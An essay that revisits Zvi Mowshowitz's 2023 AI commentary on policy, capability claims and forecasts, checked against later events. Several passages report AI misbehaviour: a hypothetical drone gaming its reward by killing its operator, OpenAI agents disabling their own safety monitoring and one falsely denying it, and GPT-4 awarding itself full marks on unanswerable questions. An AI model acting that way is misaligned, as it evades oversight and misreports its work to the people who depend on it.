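By September Hogarth was appearing before a UK Parliament committee as chair of the "Frontier AI Taskforce", a new name that better fitted its purpose. Sunak held the summit on 1 and 2 November 2023 at Bletchley Park, the site of Britain's wartime codebreaking. The United States, China and the EU signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Sunak turned the taskforce into a permanent AI Safety Institute, with Hogarth as chair. The institute began testing leading models, some before their release.

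Labour won the July 2024 election and kept the institute. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and announced that its staff would focus on serious dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, rather than on bias or freedom of speech. This was nearly the opposite of what the worried reader had predicted. The institute set up a £15 million fund for alignment research that year.

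The institute remains an active research body. In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues from the institute and the University of Oxford reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI had beaten champion debaters at persuasion and raised nearly three times as much in real donations as professional canvassers. But knowing that a model is dangerous doesn't stop anyone from releasing it. When it took office, Labour promised binding requirements for the developers of the most powerful models, but it had introduced no bill by the end of 2025. The taskforce became the kind of institution Mowshowitz hoped for, though its effect on extinction risk is much harder to judge.

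### Washington starts to pay attention

American politicians took up AI in the same weeks. On 20 June President Joe Biden met academics and campaigners in San Francisco to discuss it. Alondra Nelson, a former White House science adviser, found it promising that he was consulting people who worked on civil rights, public safety and democracy. Jess Riedel, a physicist, compared the meeting to President Roosevelt asking physicists outside the atomic bomb project about the dangers of radium paint. When someone replied that Biden had also met the heads of AI companies, Riedel said he had only dropped in on that meeting to deliver a prepared line. Mowshowitz thought the San Francisco meeting hardly mattered either way.

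The next day Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader of the Senate, called for comprehensive legislation. His five principles covered national security and jobs, responsible systems, democratic values, transparency and innovation. Mowshowitz found no sign that extinction would be part of the discussion and no detail about what the laws would contain. He feared the worst combination, in which Congress made useful AI products harder to build without reducing extinction risk. His one comfort was that the parties had not yet taken opposite sides.

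Mowshowitz saw the same lack of focus in a bill from Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat. The No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act would have denied AI companies the protection of Section 230, the American law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. Mowshowitz complained that witnesses had already told both senators plainly that Section 230 did not apply to AI. The bill could still have been worth passing, because no court had settled the question, but it had little to do with extinction. That Congress ended without passing it.

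Robin Hanson predicted that regulators would devote less than 20% of their effort to extinction or to AI taking most jobs, and that most of his followers would therefore oppose the regulations. In *AI #15*, Mowshowitz rejected that share as a test. He would support a law that was mostly about other matters if it did more good than harm overall, though he could also imagine a set of rules worse than none.

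Later events in Washington partly addressed his fear. Schumer held a series of private forums for senators that autumn, and the one on 6 December had "doomsday scenarios" in its title. In October Biden signed an executive order that required companies to report training runs above 10^26 operations, along with the results of their safety tests. Yo Shavit had recommended a similar reporting requirement in June. But Congress passed no comprehensive law, and Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

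### Anthropic asks for light audits

In June 2023 Anthropic also answered a Commerce Department request for ideas on holding AI developers to account. It suggested that developers evaluate their models against risk thresholds, stop and notify regulators when a model crossed one, and submit their models to standardised testing by outsiders who try to make them misbehave. It asked for funding for research into how models work, and for assurance that competitors could cooperate on safety without breaking antitrust law.

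Mowshowitz agreed with most of this, especially the request about antitrust. He objected to a passage in which Anthropic said auditors should be able to carry out "lightweight" assessments that did not undermine American competitiveness. "Are you taking this seriously?" he wrote. The request sounded to him like a way to make sure audits achieved nothing.

That was partly unfair, since Anthropic had asked for assessments to be robust as well as lightweight, and a lightweight audit can still be useful. But the company had an obvious interest in keeping assessments lightweight, and Mowshowitz found a more serious weakness. After a model crossed a threshold, the developer was to determine "appropriate safeguards", but the wording did not require them to bring the risk back below the threshold. A developer could therefore add some protections and carry on. He did not expect the proposals to limit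 large training runs, or to stop a model merely because it was too capable.

### Could governments license AI?

Licensing would go further than auditing, because a developer would need permission to train or release a powerful model. Altman had asked the Senate in May to require licences, and the policy researcher Lennart Heim supported them for the few companies at the frontier. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, opposed licensing. They argued that governments could not enforce it, and that it would stifle competition and increase the dangers of AI by concentrating the technology in a few companies and creating security vulnerabilities.

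Mowshowitz noticed that critics often claimed both that a licence could not be enforced and that it would keep competitors out. He thought it "really very hard" for both to be true, since a licence that nobody can enforce is unlikely to stop competitors. He allowed one exception, a licence that obstructs some developers but not enough of them to make anyone safer.

A commenter gave American restrictions on opiates as an example of that exception. The restrictions reduced the number of legal buyers, and probably total use, but they also drove many users to illegal sellers. Requiring a licence for AI could similarly discourage small, law-abiding companies while people who ignore the law carry on. Both of Kapoor and Narayanan's claims would then be true, so Mowshowitz's exception is more important than he made it sound.

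How well the comparison fits depends on how easily developers can hide. Training a frontier model in 2023 took thousands of specialised chips, which are much harder to conceal than pills. Mowshowitz made a similar point about the International Atomic Energy Agency, which monitors nuclear material. He thought a comparable system for AI had a chance if governments could control chips as they control uranium, and that the problem would be far more difficult if they couldn't. The commenter was thinking of the second case, in which better algorithms let people train dangerous models with far less computing power. Another reader compared relying on chip controls to driving a bus across a frozen lake with patches of thin ice, because the controls might work well until a discovery suddenly made them useless.

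Mowshowitz also complained that Kapoor and Narayanan's worry about concentration did not engage with the case for extinction risk. For someone who fears a race between developers, having fewer developers is part of the goal. Concentration is still a real drawback, and Mowshowitz's own list of possible catastrophes included permanent dictatorship.

Much of this disagreement came from different expectations about AI. The philosopher Seth Lazar wanted rules that did not favour one technology over another, since companies tend to get around rules written for a particular method. Mowshowitz wanted rules that discouraged large training runs and encouraged smaller, specialised systems. When Amanda Askell of Anthropic asked Lazar what would follow if AI was on course to keep improving exponentially, he said he would then argue for radical controls on frontier development, "probably a ban", which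 went further than most supporters of licensing did.

By 2026 the American government was controlling the release of some models without a licensing law. A June executive order set up a voluntary system for giving officials early access to top models and disclaimed any licensing requirement. But the same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October analysis in the legal publication Lawfare, concluded that this amounted to licensing in practice.

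## Capability news and the claims that proved false

Much of each weekly post covered new AI capabilities. In June 2023 Mowshowitz wrote about several results that held up and two widely shared claims that proved false within days. He also made or passed on forecasts about the next few years, and the outcomes of many are now known.

### Marking the working

A language model can make one mistake in the middle of a long solution and carry it through to the end. At the end of May, OpenAI's *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) compared two ways of training a second model to catch such mistakes. Outcome supervision trains this grader only on whether a solution's final answer is right, while process supervision trains it on whether each step is right. The researchers trained their process-supervised grader on about 800,000 human judgements of single steps in 75,000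 solutions written by a version of GPT-4.

"Let's Verify Step by Step" tested each grader by having it choose the best of many attempts at the same problem. The process-supervised grader estimates the chance that each step is correct and multiplies these chances together. If every step gets 98%, a five-step solution scores 90% and a twenty-step one 67%, so the method slightly favours short solutions. Choosing from 1,860 attempts per problem, this grader picked a correct answer for 78.2% of 500 competition problems. On more than 200 questions from recent exams, too new for GPT-4 to have seen in training, it scored 72.9%. The outcome-supervised grader scored 63.8%, little better than the 61.3% from taking the most common answer.

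The two graders were trained on different data, which made the comparison unfair. But process supervision also did better in a smaller experiment that used the same data for both.

Mowshowitz summarised the work as teaching GPT-4 to do better mathematics, which was slightly wrong. The researchers trained the grader but did not use it to train the model that wrote the solutions. They hoped others would, because a model rewarded for steps that people endorse should reason in ways people can follow. A model rewarded only for answers might learn to reach them by bad reasoning.

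Mowshowitz liked the idea but remembered losing marks at school for reaching right answers in the wrong way. If graders reject valid steps they don't understand, training will eliminate those steps. He thought this might improve safety by keeping a model's abilities close to human ones. He also doubted that the method would work well outside mathematics, where even philosophy professors argue about which steps are valid.

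OpenAI's instructions to its labellers support his worry. A step was acceptable only if it was correct, reasonable and limited to easily verified calculations. Labellers had to mark everything else as negative, including a correct leap that was hard to check.

A week later, in *AI #15*, Mowshowitz mentioned a paper that found that the reasoning a model writes out often differs from the reasoning that produces its answer. Eliezer Yudkowsky pointed out that this would undo the safety gains. If the written steps aren't the ones the model uses to reach its answer, approving them reveals little about how the model works.

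Process supervision had mixed success afterwards. Human labels were expensive, and *MM-PRM* (2025) describes how researchers replaced them. They had a model finish a solution many times from a given step, and counted the step as sound if enough of those attempts reached the right answer. The final answer was therefore the standard again. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) also reports that the graders typically failed on problems harder than the standard test sets.

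Researchers have since extended step-by-step grading to agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by taking a series of actions. But a rival method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, grades outcomes again, using a program to check the result. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) explains that this method is appealing because a trained model used as a grader can be fooled, and people can't easily see why it gave a score. The paper proposes using programs to check the steps as well.

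Proof-checking software largely resolves Mowshowitz's worry in mathematics, though few other subjects have anything as reliable. A checker such as Lean accepts any valid step, whether or not a human understands it. In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, and about 45% came with code for such a check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026).

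### An agent in Minecraft

The same 1 June post covered an agent that played Minecraft, a video game with no fixed goal in which players explore, gather materials and make tools. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Voyager*, used GPT-4 without training it any further. They built a system around it with three components:

- **An automatic curriculum.** GPT-4 proposes the next task, based on what the agent is carrying, what is nearby, and which tasks it has completed or failed.
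- **A loop for writing programs.** GPT-4 writes code to do the task, and the system runs it in the game. GPT-4 then sees the results and any error messages and tries again. A second instance of GPT-4 judges whether the task is done. After four failed rounds the agent moves on to another task.
- **A skill library.** The system stores each program that works. Later programs can call it, so the agent does not have to work out how to make a stick every time it needs a tool with a handle.

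Voyager found 63 different items in 160 rounds of prompting, 3.3 times as many as the next best system. The curriculum mattered most. Replacing it with random tasks cut the number of items by 93%, because many tasks are impossible without tools from earlier ones. Removing the second GPT-4's judgement cut it by 73%.

The agent made diamond tools in only one of three runs, and sometimes set itself the task of making a copper sword, which does not exist in the game. It could not see the screen and relied on a programming interface that described the world in text. Wang and colleagues compared it with general text-based agents they had adapted for Minecraft, so the competition was not very strong.

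Mowshowitz introduced Voyager with a comment from Yudkowsky, aimed at people who thought language models were fundamentally different from agents. Yudkowsky observed that researchers were deliberately building agents with an off-the-shelf language model. This proved to be the important point, because coding agents now work much as Voyager did, writing a program, running it, reading the errors and trying again. OpenAI (2026) reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* that in October its agents completed, without help, an estimated 46% of the research tasks given to them that would take a person two to four hours. It is hard to say how much of this came from Voyager, since others were already building similar agents in spring 2023.

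### Textbooks and robot arms

Microsoft's phi-1 was a small model that wrote computer code. It had 1.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, while many of its competitors had at least ten times as many. *Textbooks Are All You Need* (Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes how Microsoft trained it in four days on eight chips, using web pages selected for "textbook quality", plus textbooks and exercises written by GPT-3.5. Phi-1 solved 50.6% of the problems in HumanEval, a standard programming test, on the first try.

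Mowshowitz was impressed but thought specialisation explained much of the result, since phi-1 did little except write code. The training data also mattered, and researchers are still improving on it. *Beyond Rephrasing* (2026) reports better results from synthetic textbooks organised as whole books, though with only one training run per version, some of the difference could be chance.

DeepMind's RoboCat was a single model that could operate several kinds of robot. It learned a new task from fewer than 100 demonstrations, then practised it and trained on the resulting data. It could learn to use an unfamiliar robot arm in a few hours. Mowshowitz thought robotics still lagged behind what one would expect from AI's other abilities, and warned readers not to count on the lag lasting.

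### The drone that killed its operator

At the start of June the online magazine Vice reported that an AI-controlled drone had killed its operator in a US Air Force simulation. The drone supposedly earned points for destroying missile sites, so it killed the operator, who sometimes forbade a strike. When the Air Force penalised it for this, it destroyed the communications tower that carried the operator's orders.

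None of this had happened, even in a simulation. Vice had relied on a talk by Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the Air Force's chief of AI testing, who had said, "We were training it in simulation". Hamilton now said he had misspoken and that it was a thought experiment, which the Air Force did not need to run to know the outcome was plausible. Mowshowitz found it hard to accept that anyone could say all this by accident.

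Mowshowitz had seen the story just before publishing his 1 June post and left it out. He wrote on Twitter that he wanted to confirm the details, because it was "too perfect an illustration of the problem". The next week he admitted that he had still been too trusting. Like many other sceptics, he had assumed that the Air Force had run some kind of simulation, perhaps one rigged to produce this result, and had given too little weight to the possibility that the whole story was invented. He concluded that people who think they have found the flaw in a story tend to stop looking for a bigger one.

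Edouard Harris, whom Mowshowitz quoted, said that the story was a prepared scenario and that nobody had run a simulation or trained a model. Tyler Cowen, the economist who had criticised the extinction statement, shared Harris's explanation. Mowshowitz presented it as an example of people suspecting a rigged simulation, although Harris had said there was no simulation.

The behaviour in the story resembles a real one that researchers call specification gaming, in which an AI system earns its reward in a way its designers did not intend. The researcher Victoria Krakovna keeps a list of examples. A drone that must wait for permission to fire gains nothing by killing its operator, but one that may fire unless forbidden would have a reason to, because the operator can only stop it from firing. Mowshowitz made this distinction and thought the second version entirely plausible, but a thought experiment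 is no evidence of how often real systems would behave this way.

In October 2026, OpenAI described two real but milder incidents in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring (ABC News, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*). One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI thought this might be harmless over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation.

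### Full marks at MIT

Two weeks after the drone story, *Exploring the MIT Mathematics and EECS Curriculum Using Large Language Models* (Zhang, Florin and colleagues, 2023) reported that GPT-4 had answered all 288 questions in a test drawn from MIT's courses in mathematics, electrical engineering and computer science. None of the questions included an image.

GPT-4 scored 90% on its first attempt. The researchers then repeated the questions it had missed, using a series of prompts. They showed it similar questions with their answers, asked it to reason step by step, had it criticise its own work, and told it to answer as various experts. The score rose to 93%, 95%, 97% and finally 100%.

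GPT-4 also marked the answers by comparing them with the official solutions. The system tried the next prompt on a question only if GPT-4 had marked the last attempt as less than perfect. The system therefore used the official solutions to decide when to stop trying, which no student in an exam could do.

Three MIT undergraduates, Chowdhuri, Deshmukh and Koplow, examined the questions and prompts. They also found that the "similar" questions given to GPT-4 as examples were sometimes almost identical to the one it had to answer, so the prompt contained the solution. They began to repeat the experiment with a single attempt at each question and no examples, and about 58% of the first 96 answers they graded were correct.

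Retrying alone can turn a score like that into something close to perfect. Suppose that GPT-4 has a 58% chance of answering any question correctly, and that a perfect grader lets it try again after each failure. The chance that it fails four independent attempts is 0.42 × 0.42 × 0.42 × 0.42, or about 3%. It would therefore score

1 − 0.42⁴ ≈ 97%

without being any better at the subject. Real attempts are not independent, because a model that fails a hard question once will probably fail it again, so the true gain from retrying would be smaller. An unreliable grader or an answer in the prompt would push the score back up.

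But no number of honest attempts could have produced 100%, because about 4% of the 288 questions (about a dozen) were impossible to answer. They depended on missing diagrams or other missing information, yet GPT-4 had given itself full marks on all of them.

Mowshowitz wrote that he would have considered a claim of 95% a stretch but worth checking, whereas 100% was a clear sign that something was wrong. He admitted that this was easy to say in hindsight, since he had seen the rebuttals before the paper. He also noted that a replication can fail because its prompts are worse, so readers still had to look at the details. In this case, the details were enough to discredit the claim even without the 58% figure.

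Yudkowsky wanted a better sense of when a claim couldn't be true, but his sense of what AI couldn't do kept rejecting things that AI had actually done. This difficulty has since become worse, and by 2026 a nearly perfect score was no longer a good reason for suspicion. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got the right final answer to 49 of 50 unpublished calculations in theoretical physics. Several of its answers had at first looked wrong because the human solutions contained errors.

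### What a week's delay could catch

Mowshowitz thought publishing once a week helped him avoid false claims, because other people had time to find the mistakes. If he doubted a paper, he could hold it back until the next post and lose little by waiting. He expected some errors to get through anyway, and hoped the number was about efficient.

The delay worked well for the MIT paper, which had gone viral and had public data for critics to examine, but it didn't help with the drone story, which reached Mowshowitz as he was about to publish. He left that story out because it sounded too good, and then had a week before his next post to learn the truth.

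Waiting also helps little when outsiders cannot check a claim. The 22 June post that dismissed the MIT paper also relayed a rumour that GPT-4 was eight smaller models working together. OpenAI had kept the design secret, so another week would not have settled the matter. Waiting also does not catch a writer's own misreadings, such as Mowshowitz's summaries of the process supervision paper and of what Harris had said about the drone.

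### How the forecasts turned out

Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, expected AI to be good enough by 2026 to co-author mathematics papers. He was right, and if anything too cautious, since in one case the AI did more than a co-author's share. In November 2026 Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song solved a decades-old problem about finding the cheapest way to connect a network. They wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", as Scott Aaronson (2026) reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The three checked, simplified and clarified the work.

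Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, tried to describe "GPT-2030", the language model he expected to exist in 2030. He thought it would probably be superhuman at coding, hacking and mathematics. Mowshowitz's first thought was that progress would be surprisingly slow if models were only this capable by 2027. Another researcher, known as Xuan, thought Steinhardt's forecast unlikely if developers only added data and computing power. Mowshowitz replied that they would do many other things too. A reader pointed out that Xuan also expected this, so Mowshowitz and Xuan disagreed less than Mowshowitz had thought.

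With 2027 still a few weeks away, Mowshowitz's date looks much better than Steinhardt's. The predicted mathematical ability has arrived. In code-breaking, which is closely related to hacking, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found an attack that effectively halved the key strength of HAWK, a proposed American standard for digital signatures. Experts had studied HAWK for two years without finding the attack, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). Coding is less clear, since OpenAI's agents still failed more than half of those two-to-four-hour research tasks. Mowshowitz was also right about the "other things", which included training on answers that a program can check.

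His forecast about factual errors is harder to judge. In his 15 June post he expected that "pretty soon" fewer than 5% of the specific claims made by language models would be false, at least with good prompts and automatic checking. NPR (2026) reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* that a test of seven chatbots before the American elections of November 2026 found 14% of their answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated. An answer usually contains several claims, so the error rate per claim could still be below 5%. If each answer had four claims and the errors were independent, a rate of about 3.7% per claim would make 14% of the answers wrong. Mowshowitz had also warned that people check a source that is right 90% of the time but may stop checking one that is right 99% of the time.

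His forecast based on phi-1 has been less accurate. He expected small, specialised models to do much of the practical work, with general models routing tasks to them. The phi series soon became more general, and the *Phi-3 Technical Report* (2024) compares its models with others on common sense and logical reasoning as well as code. The leading models of 2026 are generalists that write code, do mathematics and act as agents. Developers also sell cheaper models, but these are mostly generalists too. Some systems pass requests from one model to another, though not always to reach a specialist. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, for example, its safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model.

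His prediction about programmers held up better. The investor Paul Graham had reported that one programmer felt ten times as productive with AI tools. Mowshowitz thought this person was an extreme exception, and that deciding what to build would take up more of the work as writing code became faster. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) reports that Demirer, Musolff and Yang later found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%.

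Robotics has improved, but Mowshowitz's warning had no date, so it can't strictly be proved false. Driverless cars show how uneven the progress has been. In *AI #15* he reported that Cruise, owned by General Motors, had driven a million miles in May 2023. He cautioned that this revealed little about rare disasters, because human drivers cover roughly 100 million miles for every death. That October a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street, California suspended the company's permits, and General Motors later stopped funding the service. Its rival Waymo kept expanding. But Mowshowitz had compared robotics with AI's other abilities, and after AI's progress in mathematics in 2026, the gap is probably wider than when he wrote.
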